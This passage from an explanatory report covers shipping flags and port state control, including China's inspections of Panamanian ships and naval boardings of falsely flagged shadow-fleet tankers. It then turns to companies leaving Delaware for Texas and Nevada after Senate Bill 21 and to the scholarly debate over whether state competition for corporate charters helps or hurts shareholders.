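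DeSombre's account therefore holds best for registers whose customers need to use the ports of strict states. A register can still support itself by serving ships that don't need those ports.

### Inspections as political pressure

Lloyd's List suggested that governments could squeeze the worst flags by extending port state control "to the point of overt harassment". China recently used inspections against Panama's flag, a large register, probably for reasons that had little to do with safety. After Panama ousted the Hong Kong-linked port operators, Chinese inspections of Panamanian ships rose from about 21 a month to 140 in May 2026. The Maritime Executive's *US Committee Urges Sanctions Over China's Detention of Panama-Flagged Ships* (2026) takes these figures from a report by a commission that advises the US Congress.

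China denied that it was retaliating and pointed to collisions between Panamanian ships and fishing boats. The commission called the inspections "economic coercion". It estimated that China had inspected 500 ships before quietly stopping in July, and that the campaign drove more than 80 ships from Panama's register in April and another 150 in May. The commission is not neutral about China, but the timing supports its view. A shipowner can therefore be harmed by the flag state's disputes with any country whose ports the ship needs.

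### Ships with false flags or none

Port state control doesn't cover ships that avoid the inspecting states' ports. The Paris MoU warns in its annual report of ships, some probably substandard, that pass along its members' coasts without ever stopping at a port there. Many belong to the shadow fleet, the tankers that carry oil for Russia, Iran and other countries under sanctions.

These ships often change flags several times, and some claim a flag without the state's knowledge. The tanker Sun claimed Cameroon's flag in 2026 after sailing under false flags of Timor-Leste and Benin, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Stops Sixth Shadow Fleet Tanker Suspected of False Flag* (2026). Another tanker, the Midas, flew Panama's flag when it loaded at a Russian oil terminal in May 2026. The United States sanctioned it that month for carrying Iranian oil. By July it had been renamed the Midag and was falsely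 claiming the flag of landlocked Zimbabwe, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian "shadow fleet" tanker* (2026).

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has identified 587 ships with false flags. Sometimes the whole register is a fraud, with a website and certificates but no government behind it. An inspector checking a certificate may not know whom to ask. By January 2025, only 62 member states had told the IMO which offices could register ships for them, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Investigation Into Flags of Convenience and Unfavorable Conditions* (2025).

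A ship flying a false flag risks being boarded by foreign warships. On the high seas, normally only the flag state can stop a ship, but Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets any warship board a vessel if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality. A ship that switches between flags for convenience can also count as stateless.

European navies used this rule repeatedly in 2026. By the end of August, an EU naval mission in the Mediterranean had boarded six tankers to check their flags. It boarded the Midag on 13 November and let it sail on. On 1 December, Spanish forces boarded the Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea, photographed its papers, confirmed that it had no valid flag and let it go. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that Article 110 allows a navy to verify a ship's nationality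 but does not automatically allow it to seize the ship over sanctions. The findings may still lead to new sanctions or to action at the next port.

Britain went further in June 2026, when Royal Marines boarded the Cameroon-flagged tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel. The authorities planned to take it to an anchorage off the south coast for a safety inspection. The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) notes that other European states had often released such tankers once the courts had dealt with their irregular papers.

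The United States has acted most forcefully. In December 2025 it seized the tanker Skipper off Venezuela, and Guyana said the ship had been falsely flying the Guyanese flag. American forces then pursued another tanker, the Bella 1, across the Atlantic. During the chase, Russia gave it permission to fly the Russian flag under a new name, the Marinera. The Americans treated it as stateless and seized it in January 2026 over Russian protests. A flag protects a ship only as far as other states choose to honour it, which they usually do, partly because states with merchant ships want their own flags respected in return.

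A flag state can also agree to give up some of that protection. In 1925 Panama let the United States board Panamanian ships suspected of smuggling alcohol within an hour's sailing of American waters. The United States also pressed Panama to cancel smugglers' registrations (Montero Llácer 2003, *Open registers*). Western governments are trying something similar with the shadow fleet. France and Britain called a meeting in Paris for 4 December 2026 to consider boarding more ships and pressing flag states harder to deregister ships linked to Russia.

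### The American inquiry into flags

In May 2025 the Federal Maritime Commission, the US agency that regulates ocean shipping, opened an inquiry into whether other countries' flagging practices harm American trade. In its order, the commission accused some countries of a "race to the bottom" and argued that the IMO could not solve the problem because it cannot punish states that ignore its rules.

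The commission can limit how often a ship sails to American ports, bar some cargoes and charge fees, which Tono puts at up to $1 million a voyage in *Flags of Convenience Part Two*. It can also have ships under particular flags refused clearance, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Federal Maritime Commission flags of convenience investigation advances* (2025), and Liberia or Panama could hardly ignore a threat to shut their ships out of American ports.

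About 40 comments arrived by the August 2025 deadline. Seafarers' unions supported the inquiry, several in nearly identical letters. Cyprus objected to the ITF's label "flag of convenience", and the International Chamber of Shipping warned the commission against relying on the ITF's criteria. Liberia replied that some of the best-performing registers are now open registers, a claim the detention figures only partly support.

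The Marshall Islands pointed out an error in the commission's order, which had linked the Marshall Islands flag to the Dali, the container ship that brought down a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024. The Dali had left the Marshall Islands register in 2016 and was flying the flag of Singapore, whose ships have one of the best inspection records in European ports. The accident is therefore poor evidence against lax flags.

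The inquiry has not yet led to any measures. In June 2026 the commission's chair, Laura DiBella, told Congress that it was still reviewing the comments and deciding on next steps, according to *Testimony of Chairman DiBella Before Congress*. The inquiry could lead to fees on ships, which the commission has proposed in a separate case. It began to investigate Spain in December 2024 for turning away American ships, and in October 2026 it proposed a fee of $200,000 a voyage on every Spanish-flagged ship, according to MarineLink's *FMC Proposes Remedies to Counteract Unfavorable Spanish Shipping Conditions* (2026).

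Meanwhile the commission has defended Panama's register, the oldest open one. Marvin (2026), in *Lucy Marvin's Maritime Musings*, reports that after China detained Panamanian ships, DiBella raised the possibility of measures against Chinese-controlled carriers. Panamanian ships carry a good deal of American trade, so the United States has its own reasons to want other states to honour Panama's flag.

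## How does Delaware keep its hold on company law, and why have some firms left?

Under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware law governs how a Delaware company treats its shareholders, even if all the company's offices are in another state. Courts in other states generally apply Delaware law to these matters too. Those states therefore lack the hold that port states have over foreign ships, which they can inspect because the ships have to enter their harbours. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the US Supreme Court explained that without the doctrine a company could face conflicting demands. For example, if every state with resident shareholders could set the rules for electing directors, a company might be unable to hold an election that satisfied them all.

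The internal affairs doctrine covers how shareholders elect directors, what duties directors owe them, who must approve a merger and when a shareholder may sue. It doesn't cover a company's dealings with anyone else. DoorDash's shareholders voted in 2026 to move the delivery company's legal home from Delaware to Nevada (Sheehan, 2026, *DoorDash Picks Nevada Over Delaware, Another Win For Lombardo's Business Climate*). New York's labour law will still apply to its couriers in that state, and New York's consumer law will still apply to its customers there. The company will also still owe tax in the states where it does business.

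California applies some of its own shareholder protections to unlisted companies incorporated in other states if they do most of their business in California and Californians hold most of their shares. But Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply those rules to a Delaware company in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005).

Federal securities law applies to listed companies whichever state they incorporate in. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is preparing to return oversight of shareholder proposals to the states, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. If it does, a company's choice of state would also affect whether a small investor can put a resolution to a vote.

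### How a company moves

In April 2026 the software company Datadog, which has its head office in New York, moved its legal home from Delaware to Nevada. In a move like this, the board adopts a plan of conversion and recommends it to the shareholders. A listed company sends them a proxy statement, which gives the board's reasons and compares the two states' laws. If the shareholders approve, the company files a certificate of conversion in Delaware and new founding documents in the other state. It remains the same legal person, with the same property, contracts and debts.

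Until 2022, Delaware required every shareholder to consent to such a conversion. Companies that wanted to leave could instead merge into a subsidiary in the new state, which took only a majority. The legislature then amended section 266 of Delaware's company code to require a majority of the outstanding voting shares for a conversion.

Even a majority can be hard to reach. Archer Aviation, a Californian aircraft maker, asked its shareholders in June 2026 to approve a move to Texas. According to LexBlog, they cast 234 million votes in favour and 45 million against, but brokers held another 202 million shares whose owners had given no instructions. Many other shareholders did not take part. The supporters had only 31 per cent of the total vote, so the proposal failed.

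A company with a dominant shareholder can avoid that risk. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, moved to Texas in December 2025 without a shareholder meeting, after holders of about 78 per cent of the votes consented in writing.

Foley & Lardner's *DExit One Year Later* lists the main drawbacks of leaving as preparing the proxy statement, the risk that shareholders refuse and the risk of a lawsuit over the reasons given. ("DExit" is the press's word for departures from Delaware.) The savings recur every year. Sonoma Pharmaceuticals paid Delaware $200,000 a year and expected to pay Nevada $650, according to Anderson's *The race for corporate America* (2026). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DExit* (2025) reports that TripAdvisor put its own annual bill at $500 in Nevada and $250,725 in Delaware, which was about the most Delaware charged any company at the time. Such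 sums matter to a small drug company, but they can't explain why Dell, which was worth $258 billion, left.

### What Delaware sells and what it earns

New Jersey was the favoured home of large American companies until 1913, when it tightened its law on monopolies and Delaware took its place. Delaware's main attraction today is the Court of Chancery, where judges who specialise in business disputes decide cases without a jury. A century of their rulings gives lawyers a precedent for most situations. Edwards and Chatman (2026), in *How Misinformation Is Muddying the Dexit Debate*, call Delaware law a common language among American business lawyers. A lawyer in Chicago can advise on a Delaware merger without learning an unfamiliar code.

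The legislature also revises the company statute often. In early 2024, the Court of Chancery ruled that a common type of shareholder agreement gave away too much of the board's power, and that a board had approved a merger agreement that was not complete enough. Both rulings cast doubt on routine practices, and the legislature overrode them the same year.

Franchise tax and similar fees supplied 26.6 per cent of Delaware's net revenue in the year to June 2026, according to Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026). The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 1985 that this dependence attracts companies, because Delaware would put too much revenue at risk by turning its law against them. This dependence also makes a company's threat to leave more credible as a bargaining tool.

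Delaware has more than 2.1 million registered entities, and private companies pay about two-thirds of its franchise revenue. Few of these private companies have outside shareholders who might sue over a deal with a founder, so they have less reason to care about the rulings that upset Tesla and Meta.

### Musk's pay and the rulings on controlling shareholders

American courts usually leave business decisions to directors. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors acted in good faith and on proper information, and most lawsuits against them fail early. A much stricter test, entire fairness, can apply when a controlling shareholder has a personal interest in a deal. The defendants may then have to prove at trial that both the price and the negotiations were fair.

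On 30 January 2024, in *Tornetta v. Musk*, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Court of Chancery cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion Tesla pay plan. Musk held only 21.9 per cent of the shares, and the shareholders had approved the plan in 2018. But McCormick found that Musk had controlled the negotiations, partly because he had close ties to the people negotiating for Tesla, and she therefore applied the strict test.

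Musk told followers never to incorporate in Delaware, and Tesla moved to Texas in June 2024 with 63 per cent of the vote. Its shareholders also approved the pay plan a second time. According to *Is “DExit” real?* by Hoggatt, Litowitz and colleagues, McCormick ruled in December 2024 that the second vote could not restore the plan, and awarded the plaintiff's lawyers $345 million.

Delaware's Supreme Court restored the plan on 19 December 2025. Husch Blackwell's *DEXIT* explains that the judges found that cancelling the whole plan was an improper remedy and awarded one dollar in nominal damages instead. By then Tesla had been a Texas company for 18 months.

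Another ruling affected more companies. When the holding company IAC separated from Match Group, the dating-app business it controlled, minority shareholders sued, saying IAC had benefited at their expense. According to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the defendants had used two protections, approval by a committee of directors and a vote of the other shareholders, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the case. In April 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision because one committee member was not independent of IAC. It also held that a company needed both protections to avoid the strict test in any deal that gave a controlling shareholder a special benefit. Many lawyers had thought that only buyouts of minority shareholders required both.

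The Delaware courts let companies leave. When TripAdvisor's board decided to move to Nevada, shareholders argued that the directors and the controlling shareholder, Greg Maffei, were seeking protection from lawsuits. The Court of Chancery let the case proceed under the strict test. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Maffei v. Palkon* on 4 February 2025, finding that any future benefit from weaker liability was too speculative. Boards can therefore usually rely on the business judgment rule when they decide to leave, unless the move would help them with a specific problem, such as a pending lawsuit.

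### Senate Bill 21

Delaware's legislature began work on Senate Bill 21 two weeks after the TripAdvisor ruling, and the bill became law on 25 March 2025. Under the new law, a shareholder without a majority counts as controlling only if they hold at least a third of the votes and have the practical power to run the company, so Musk's 21.9 per cent would not have been enough.

The bill also reversed much of the Match ruling. As Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains, approval by an independent committee or a majority of the other shareholders is now enough for most deals with a controlling shareholder. Only a deal that takes the company private still needs both. If a deal meets these conditions, the court can't block it or award damages for a breach of directors' duties. The bill also limited the company records shareholders can demand,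 which they often use to prepare lawsuits.

The new rules on approval applied to past deals too, unless someone had sued by 17 February 2025. This led to a test case over Clearway Energy, which had completed an asset purchase with its majority shareholder in April 2024. According to a filing by the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025), a committee had approved the deal but the shareholders had never voted on it. A shareholder named Rutledge sued in May 2025, too late for the old rules to apply, and argued that the new ones violated the state constitution.

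Rutledge's two main arguments were that the bill took away the Court of Chancery's remedies for an unfair deal, though the constitution protects the court's powers, and that it removed claims shareholders already had when it passed. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both on 27 February 2026, as Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) describes. The judges reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear such claims and that the legislature had only changed the standard for deciding them. They doubted that shareholders had a vested right to the old standard, and said that even if they did, an economic law needed only a reasonable relation to a legitimate aim.

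#### Repair or concession?

Law firms that advise companies tend to describe the bill as a fix for legal uncertainty. Paul Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* says it provided "much needed certainty", and Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) traces the earlier uncertainty to rulings such as Match. Critics called it the "Billionaire's Bill". According to Husch Blackwell, documents CNBC released showed that the governor's office had worked on the draft with lawyers from Tesla, which had already left Delaware, and Meta, which was reportedly considering it.

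"Repair" is a fair description of the new definition of control. Before the bill, a founder with 20 or 30 per cent of the votes couldn't know in advance whether a judge would decide they controlled the company. The word fits the new approval rule less well, because the Match ruling was already clear that companies should use a fully independent committee and hold a shareholder vote. The legislature replaced that demanding rule with a lighter one and applied it to deals already done.

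Companies that wanted the change could threaten to leave Delaware. An outside shareholder can sell shares but can't move the company to a stricter state. Still, shareholders indirectly bear the cost of lawsuits, such as the $345 million award in the Tesla case, so some may also have gained from the bill. Studies of how company values respond to such laws are a better test of whether shareholders gain than the drafters' motives are.

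A recent case shows that judges still have considerable discretion. In October 2026, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster blocked the internet company Cloudflare's plan to preserve its two founders' voting control. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that Laster thought shareholders had a reasonable chance of proving that the directors' committee had acted to appease the founders. The bill requires a committee to act in good faith, and Laster reads this to mean that even an independent and careful committee can fail the test.

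Tian (2026), in *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court*, argues that this reading leaves the bill with little force. He objects that Laster inferred possible bad faith partly from the board's use of the messaging app Signal and the chief executive's temper. If the Supreme Court upholds the ruling, the bill will have helped founders less than its critics feared and given companies less certainty than its supporters promised. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that Cloudflare can seek an immediate appeal and that in January the court will hear a similar dispute over Meta's plan for non-voting shares.

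### What Texas and Nevada offer

Texas and Nevada rewrote their company laws in 2025. The table compares those laws with Delaware's, drawing mainly on Husch Blackwell and on Hoggatt and colleagues.

| | Delaware since Senate Bill 21 | Texas | Nevada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deals with a controlling shareholder | Protected if an independent committee or the other shareholders approve; buyouts need both | Law still developing | Presumed fair if disinterested directors approve |
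| Lawsuits against directors | Business judgment rule comes mainly from court rulings | Business judgment rule written into statute | Liability only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law |
| Who can sue on the company's behalf | Any shareholder, subject to procedural rules | Company may require a stake of up to 3 per cent | Any shareholder, subject to procedural rules |
| Court | Court of Chancery, no juries | Business Court since 2024; companies can require shareholders to waive a jury | Business divisions of ordinary courts, with elected judges; companies can rule out juries |

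The Texas ownership threshold can prevent nearly all shareholders from suing on a company's behalf. When Tesla moved, 3 per cent of its shares would have cost about $17 billion. Texas also lets companies refuse to hand over emails and text messages, unless the messages carry out an official company action.

The Texas Business Court received 192 cases in its first year and issued 42 written opinions. In an early case, minority investors in an energy partnership said that the managing partners had forced them out at too low a price. The judge held eight hearings, issued five opinions within nine months and enforced the partnership agreement as written. That is fast, but 42 opinions settle far fewer questions than a century of Delaware cases. Nevada's courts have had business divisions since 2000, but a dedicated court with appointed judges would need approval from the legislature and the voters.

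A change of government could also alter how Texas treats companies. On 3 November 2026, Texans elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, and replaced all three judges on the court that hears appeals from the Business Court. Hinojosa will choose the Business Court's judges in 2028. Newsday argues that Texas, unlike Delaware, earns too little from incorporations for the money to restrain its politicians. But the 2025 statutes remain in force, and Republicans still control the state senate and supreme court.

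Virtu Financial, a trading firm, still announced its move from Delaware to Texas the day after the election. It is defending a lawsuit in Laster's court (Tian 2026, *Delaware’s federal court forced litigation funders into the open*).

### How many companies have left?

*DExit Trends*, by the consulting firm Analysis Group, tracks listed companies worth at least $250 million. Between 1 January 2024 and 1 July 2026, 33 of them moved out of Delaware and five moved in. The 33 are equivalent to less than 1 per cent of all US-based listed companies of that size, though they include Tesla and Dell. ExxonMobil also moved to Texas in 2026, but it came from New Jersey, so it isn't among the 33.

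Departures have accelerated. Delaware gained a net four such companies in 2022 and 2023, then lost 11 in the next 18 months. In the first half of 2026, 12 left and one arrived. The bill may have persuaded some companies to stay, but it didn't end the departures. Foley & Lardner points out that it left the franchise tax unchanged and only partly reduced the cost of lawsuits. Months after the bill passed, Coinbase's chief legal officer complained that the Court of Chancery was "rife with unpredictable outcomes", according to Mayer Brown (2026).

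Companies with powerful founders have led the move out of Delaware. At six of the 12 companies that left in the first half of 2026, one shareholder held more than a third of the votes. One of these shareholders, Michael Dell, held 78 per cent. But the trucking company ArcBest and the pawnbroker FirstCash also left, and their largest shareholder, the fund manager BlackRock, held only 15 and 11 per cent respectively. Their proposals to leave passed with 63 and 54 per cent support.

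Delaware remains far ahead of other states. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies by revenue are incorporated there. Of the companies worth more than $250 million that went public in the first half of 2026, 87 per cent were Delaware companies, up from 77 per cent in 2025. But Delaware's share by market value in that half-year was only 7 per cent, because SpaceX, valued at $1.77 trillion, went public as a Texas company. Foley & Lardner puts Delaware's 2025 share at 62 per cent and Nevada's at 17 per cent. That count may include smaller companies, which have more reason to care about Nevada's low fees.

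Scholars disagree about what these figures mean for Delaware. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge thinks the departures pose little serious threat. Edwards and Chatman agree with much of his analysis but see new signs that Delaware's hold is weakening, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026). One sign is that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz left and publicly urged others to follow, which could influence the start-ups it funds.

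Edwards's broader list, which includes small companies and partnerships, shows 32 announced moves out of Delaware in 2026 up to early July, counting Archer's failed attempt, and five moves in. Sixteen of the 32 were to Texas, where 11 of the companies already had their head office. None of the 13 companies bound for Nevada had its head office there. Nevada is therefore more like an open ship registry than Texas is, because it attracts companies with its law and low fees.

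## Does competition for company charters improve the law or weaken it?

Delaware relaxed its rules on controlling shareholders in 2025 while companies were threatening to leave, and critics said the change would hurt outside shareholders. The law professor William Cary made a similar complaint in 1974, when he called the competition between American states for companies a "race for the bottom". Scholars have argued about whether he was right ever since. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano 2014) reviews the debate from the view that competition helps shareholders.

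Cary argued that Delaware has reason to please managers, because they have the most say in where a company incorporates and the state earns much of its revenue from companies. In his view, other states copy Delaware to keep their own companies, so shareholders get weak protection everywhere. *The Irrelevance of Delaware Corporate Law* (Rhee, 2023) reports that Cary thought Delaware's court rulings supported this argument and that he wanted federal company law instead.

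Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that competition for charters leads to a race to the top. If a company's law lets managers enrich themselves, investors pay less for its shares, so the company finds it harder to raise money and falls behind its competitors. Eventually it fails, or a bidder buys the cheap shares, takes control and dismisses the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs will therefore choose a state whose law protects investors, and states that want to attract companies will offer it.

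Cary and Winter both assumed that companies could cheaply reincorporate in another state and that states wanted their fees. They disagreed about whether managers could choose a law that investors dislike without suffering for it.

### Share prices when companies move

Romano's main evidence comes from event studies, which examine how share prices respond to news. The researcher estimates how much a company's share price would have moved anyway, given the rest of the market, and subtracts that from the actual change to get the "abnormal return". If this is usually positive when companies announce a change in their state of incorporation, investors presumably expect to gain from the new state's law.

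Romano counts eight event studies of companies that moved their legal home from one state to another, mostly to Delaware. All eight found positive returns, averaging 1.28 per cent, or about $13 million for a company worth $1 billion. Five found statistically significant gains around the announcement, and two found gains significant only at the weaker 10 per cent level. The earliest study found gains spread over the two years before the move, which suggests that some companies move when they are already doing well.

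Companies also tend to move shortly before a merger, a share sale or some other big change, so investors may be reacting to the planned change rather than the move. To check this, Romano (1985) grouped moves by the plans that came with them and found no significant difference in returns between the groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but the groups were small, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

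Romano thinks Delaware's dependence on company fees keeps its law attractive. The fees supplied an average of 17 per cent of the state's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000.

### Where managers have more to lose

Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law*, accept that competition may work well on many questions. They expect it to fail where a rule matters a great deal to managers personally and their interests conflict with those of shareholders. Their main example is the hostile takeover, in which a bidder buys a company against the wishes of its managers and usually replaces them.

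Suppose a chief executive owns 1 per cent of a company worth $1 billion, and a law against takeovers would reduce the value of its shares by 0.4 per cent. The chief executive would lose $40,000 but might keep a job that pays millions, while the other shareholders would lose nearly $4 million. Such a law also weakens the threat of takeover that Winter was counting on, because a bidder can no longer easily buy a badly run company and dismiss its managers.

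The 0.4 per cent figure comes from an event study by Jonathan Karpoff and Paul Malatesta (1989) of 40 takeover laws in 26 states. They found that share prices fell around newspaper reports of the laws but not around the legislative votes, so the size of the fall is uncertain. More than 40 states now have such laws. Romano concedes that these laws are the strongest evidence against competition between states.

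Romano responds that Delaware was slow to pass takeover laws and made them milder than most. Investors also resisted the harshest state laws with some success. Pennsylvania passed an unusually severe law in 1990, but most of the state's listed companies opted out of it after pressure from large investors. Romano doubts that federal law would have been better, because most of the takeover bills before Congress in the 1980s would also have made bids harder.

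Bebchuk and colleagues argue that states gain companies by passing takeover laws. Bebchuk and Cohen found that states with more of these laws kept more of their local companies. California had none and lost many companies to Delaware. But Romano points out that companies were leaving California well before takeover laws mattered, because its courts were unpredictable. The link disappeared in two other studies, by Robert Daines and Marcel Kahan, that accounted for other features of state law. Eldar and Magnolfi, in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, reran the test, allowing for fixed differences between states, and found the opposite. The evidence that takeover laws hurt shareholders is therefore stronger than the evidence that they attract companies.

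Bebchuk and colleagues also identify a logical problem with every study comparing Delaware with other states. Competition could make the law worse everywhere and still leave Delaware slightly ahead, because it has better courts and more precedents. To know whether competition helps, one would have to compare today's law with the law America would have without competition, which nobody can observe. Similarly, if states copy one another, shareholders may do equally well in all of them, whether competition has made the law better or worse.

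### Is a Delaware company worth more?

Many studies of Delaware's effect use Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If a company's assets would cost $100 million to replace, and its shares and debt are together worth $150 million, its Q is 1.5. If a similar Delaware company had a Q of 1.575, investors would be valuing the same assets 5 per cent more highly, a difference of $7.5 million. Instead of replacement cost, researchers usually use the assets' value in the company's accounts, which leaves out much of what a modern company owns, such as its reputation and its employees' skills.

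Daines used Tobin's Q in a 2001 study, and Guhan Subramanian repeated the analysis with later data in 2004. In *The Delaware Delusion* (2015), Anderson and Manns instead studied mergers that moved a company's assets from one state's law to another's. Rhee compared several ratios that investors commonly use, such as share price to earnings.

| Study | Method | Sample | Years | Result for Delaware |
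| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daines | Tobin's Q | 4,481 listed companies | 1981–1996 | Worth 5% more |
| Subramanian | Tobin's Q | Listed companies | 1991 to about 2000 | Worth 2–3% more until 1996, no significant difference afterwards |
| Anderson and Manns | Share prices when mergers are announced | 635 mergers | 2001–2011 | Moving into Delaware law 0.2 points worse than moving out (95% interval: 1.47 worse to 1.11 better) |
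| Rhee | Average of six market ratios | 413 of the Fortune 500 | 2015–2019 | Companies elsewhere 4.1% higher, 0.5% lower or 6.2% higher, depending on how extreme values are treated |

#### Daines and Subramanian

In Daines's raw data, the average Q was 1.73 for Delaware companies and 1.65 for the rest. The medians were closer, at 1.31 and 1.28. The estimate of 5 per cent allows for differences in the companies' investment opportunities and other characteristics. Daines found that Delaware companies were more likely to receive takeover bids, and suggested that investors paid more for Delaware shares partly because a bidder might later buy them at a premium.

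Bebchuk and colleagues noticed that the premium varied far too much from year to year for changes in Delaware's law to explain. It was 12 per cent in 1986 and 5 per cent in 1987, then 4 per cent in 1991 and 12 per cent in 1992. The relative prices of different types of company often swing like this, so Delaware may have attracted companies of a type that investors favoured in some years.

They also asked why so many companies would stay away from Delaware if moving there could raise their value by 5 per cent. Companies that turn down such a gain must differ from those that take it, and that difference could explain the gap in value. In Bebchuk and Cohen's data, company characteristics of the kind Daines controlled for explained only 13 per cent of the choice between Delaware and other states, and whatever explains the rest could also affect Q.

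Subramanian suggests that the premium may have disappeared because investors had recently seen three Delaware companies fight off hostile bids and concluded that Delaware boards could simply refuse an offer. Bebchuk and colleagues object that Delaware law had largely allowed this for years. Romano suggests that other states may have caught up by copying Delaware's law, in which case the premium disappeared because competition worked.

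Other studies of the same period reached different results. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found that Delaware companies had a lower Q on average in the 1990s, while Michal Barzuza and David Smith found a higher one in data for 1990 to 2011. The effect is unlikely to be large, since its sign changes with the sample and the controls.

#### Anderson and Manns on mergers

When a company from one state buys a company from another, the acquired company's assets come under the law of the buyer's state. Companies rarely merge in order to change their governing law, so studying mergers avoids some of the problems with studying voluntary moves. In Anderson and Manns's sample, 113 mergers brought a company from another state under Delaware law and 140 took a Delaware company out of it. The other 382 did neither.

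For each merger, they measured the combined abnormal return of the buyer and the target over three days around the announcement. For example, if a target makes up a quarter of the combined value and its shares rise by 40 per cent while the buyer's fall by 10 per cent, the pair gains 2.5 per cent. They adjusted for the size of the companies, whether the buyer paid in cash or shares, and other features of the deal. Mergers into Delaware did not produce higher returns than mergers out of it, as they should have if investors valued Delaware law.

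The result counts against a large premium but not a small one. Suppose again that targets make up a quarter of the combined value, and that assets are worth 2 per cent more under Delaware law. A merger into Delaware would then add 0.5 per cent to the combined value, and a merger out would subtract the same amount. This 1-percentage-point gap is within the study's margin of error. A premium of 5 per cent would produce a gap of 2.5 points, which the study would have detected. If targets made up a smaller share of the combined value, the study could miss larger premiums too.

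If Delaware law adds so little, its popularity needs another explanation. Anderson and Manns think that lawyers recommend Delaware out of habit and because they know its law. In one survey they cite, more than 95 per cent of lawyers representing companies selling shares or those companies' banks said they were not comfortable using the law of the company's home state unless they practised there. Alternatively, most companies, in Delaware and elsewhere, may already have chosen the state that suits them.

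#### Rhee on the largest companies

Rhee compared 281 Delaware companies with 132 from other states. He divided the value of each company by its assets, revenue and two measures of profit, and the value of its shares by its earnings and the book value of its equity. Companies outside Delaware had higher averages for most of these ratios in two of the three versions of the data. He calls the evidence conclusive, which is too strong for a comparison of averages. The companies in the two groups were similar in size, but the groups had different mixes of industries, and ratios within some industries differed by more than 10 per cent in either direction.

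Rhee also left out 29 companies that had been acquired, merged or restructured, because their data were incomplete. If Daines was right that Delaware companies were worth more because they were easier to take over, Rhee's sample is missing some of the companies whose shareholders would have gained most.

Rhee's second argument does not depend on the ratios. If moving to Delaware raised a company's value by even 1 per cent, hedge funds would buy shares in companies incorporated in other states and press them to move. He sees no sign of this. Eldar and Magnolfi cite reports from 2017 of activist investors demanding a move to Delaware, but those demands were part of wider campaigns to change how companies were run.

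### Nevada's experiment with weaker liability

Nevada is a more direct test because it deliberately made its law more lenient than Delaware's. Nevada companies could already adopt charter clauses protecting managers from liability for breaching their duty of loyalty, the duty to act in good faith for the company's benefit. In 2001 the legislature made this protection automatic.

Eldar and Magnolfi followed 8,769 listed companies, excluding banks and utilities, from 1995 to 2013. Over that period, Nevada's share of all incorporations rose from 2.3 to 10.4 per cent and Delaware's from 50.6 to 64.2 per cent. The average Nevada company had assets of $360 million, compared with $2 billion for the average Delaware company. Large institutions such as pension funds held 10 per cent of the shares in the average Nevada company and 39 per cent in the average Delaware company.

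Only 588 of the companies in Eldar and Magnolfi's wider database ever moved to another state. Eldar and Magnolfi did not assume that the others were content, because in their model a company reconsiders its state only in some years, when a better law elsewhere seems worth the effort of looking into it. They estimate that companies of average size and institutional ownership dislike both takeover laws and legal protection for officers, and that the companies drawn to Nevada are small ones with few institutional shareholders.

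The model also predicts that Delaware would lose about 11 per cent of its market share and between $35 million and $70 million a year in franchise tax if it adopted stronger protection against takeovers. This supports Winter, since it means a state can lose business by favouring managers. But the model measures which laws companies choose, not whether their shareholders gain. The data also end long before Tesla and Dell, both large companies with many institutional investors, left Delaware.

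To look for harm to investors, Barzuza and Smith counted how often companies had to correct their published accounts, which usually makes the share price fall. Nevada companies did so significantly more often than others, even when matched with similar Delaware companies. Barzuza and Smith argue that this is because managers who want to exploit shareholders choose Nevada for its lax law.

The legal scholar Larry Ribstein offered a more innocent explanation. Small, young companies often can't afford the systems that catch accounting errors, and a single baseless lawsuit can seriously harm them, so weaker liability may suit their shareholders as well as their managers. Nevada companies did not have a significantly lower Tobin's Q than companies elsewhere, which is more consistent with Ribstein's explanation than with widespread looting. Romano considers the question open. Even if Barzuza and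 Smith are right about who goes to Nevada, the law may not have caused the errors, because careless managers may have chosen Nevada and would have made the same mistakes elsewhere.

### Do the states compete at all?

Nevada is unusual in openly trying to win companies from other states. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that almost no state except Delaware does so. Other states had not set up courts like Delaware's or charged comparable fees, their officials showed little interest in attracting companies, and they had little to gain from it. If that is right, Delaware has no serious competitor, and neither Cary's prediction nor Winter's has to come true.

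Romano replies that states compete defensively, to keep the companies they have. The best example began in 1985, when Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving a merger without informing themselves properly, even though the price was well above the market price. Insurance for directors was already becoming scarce and expensive, and companies feared that good directors would refuse to serve. Delaware then let shareholders vote to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness.

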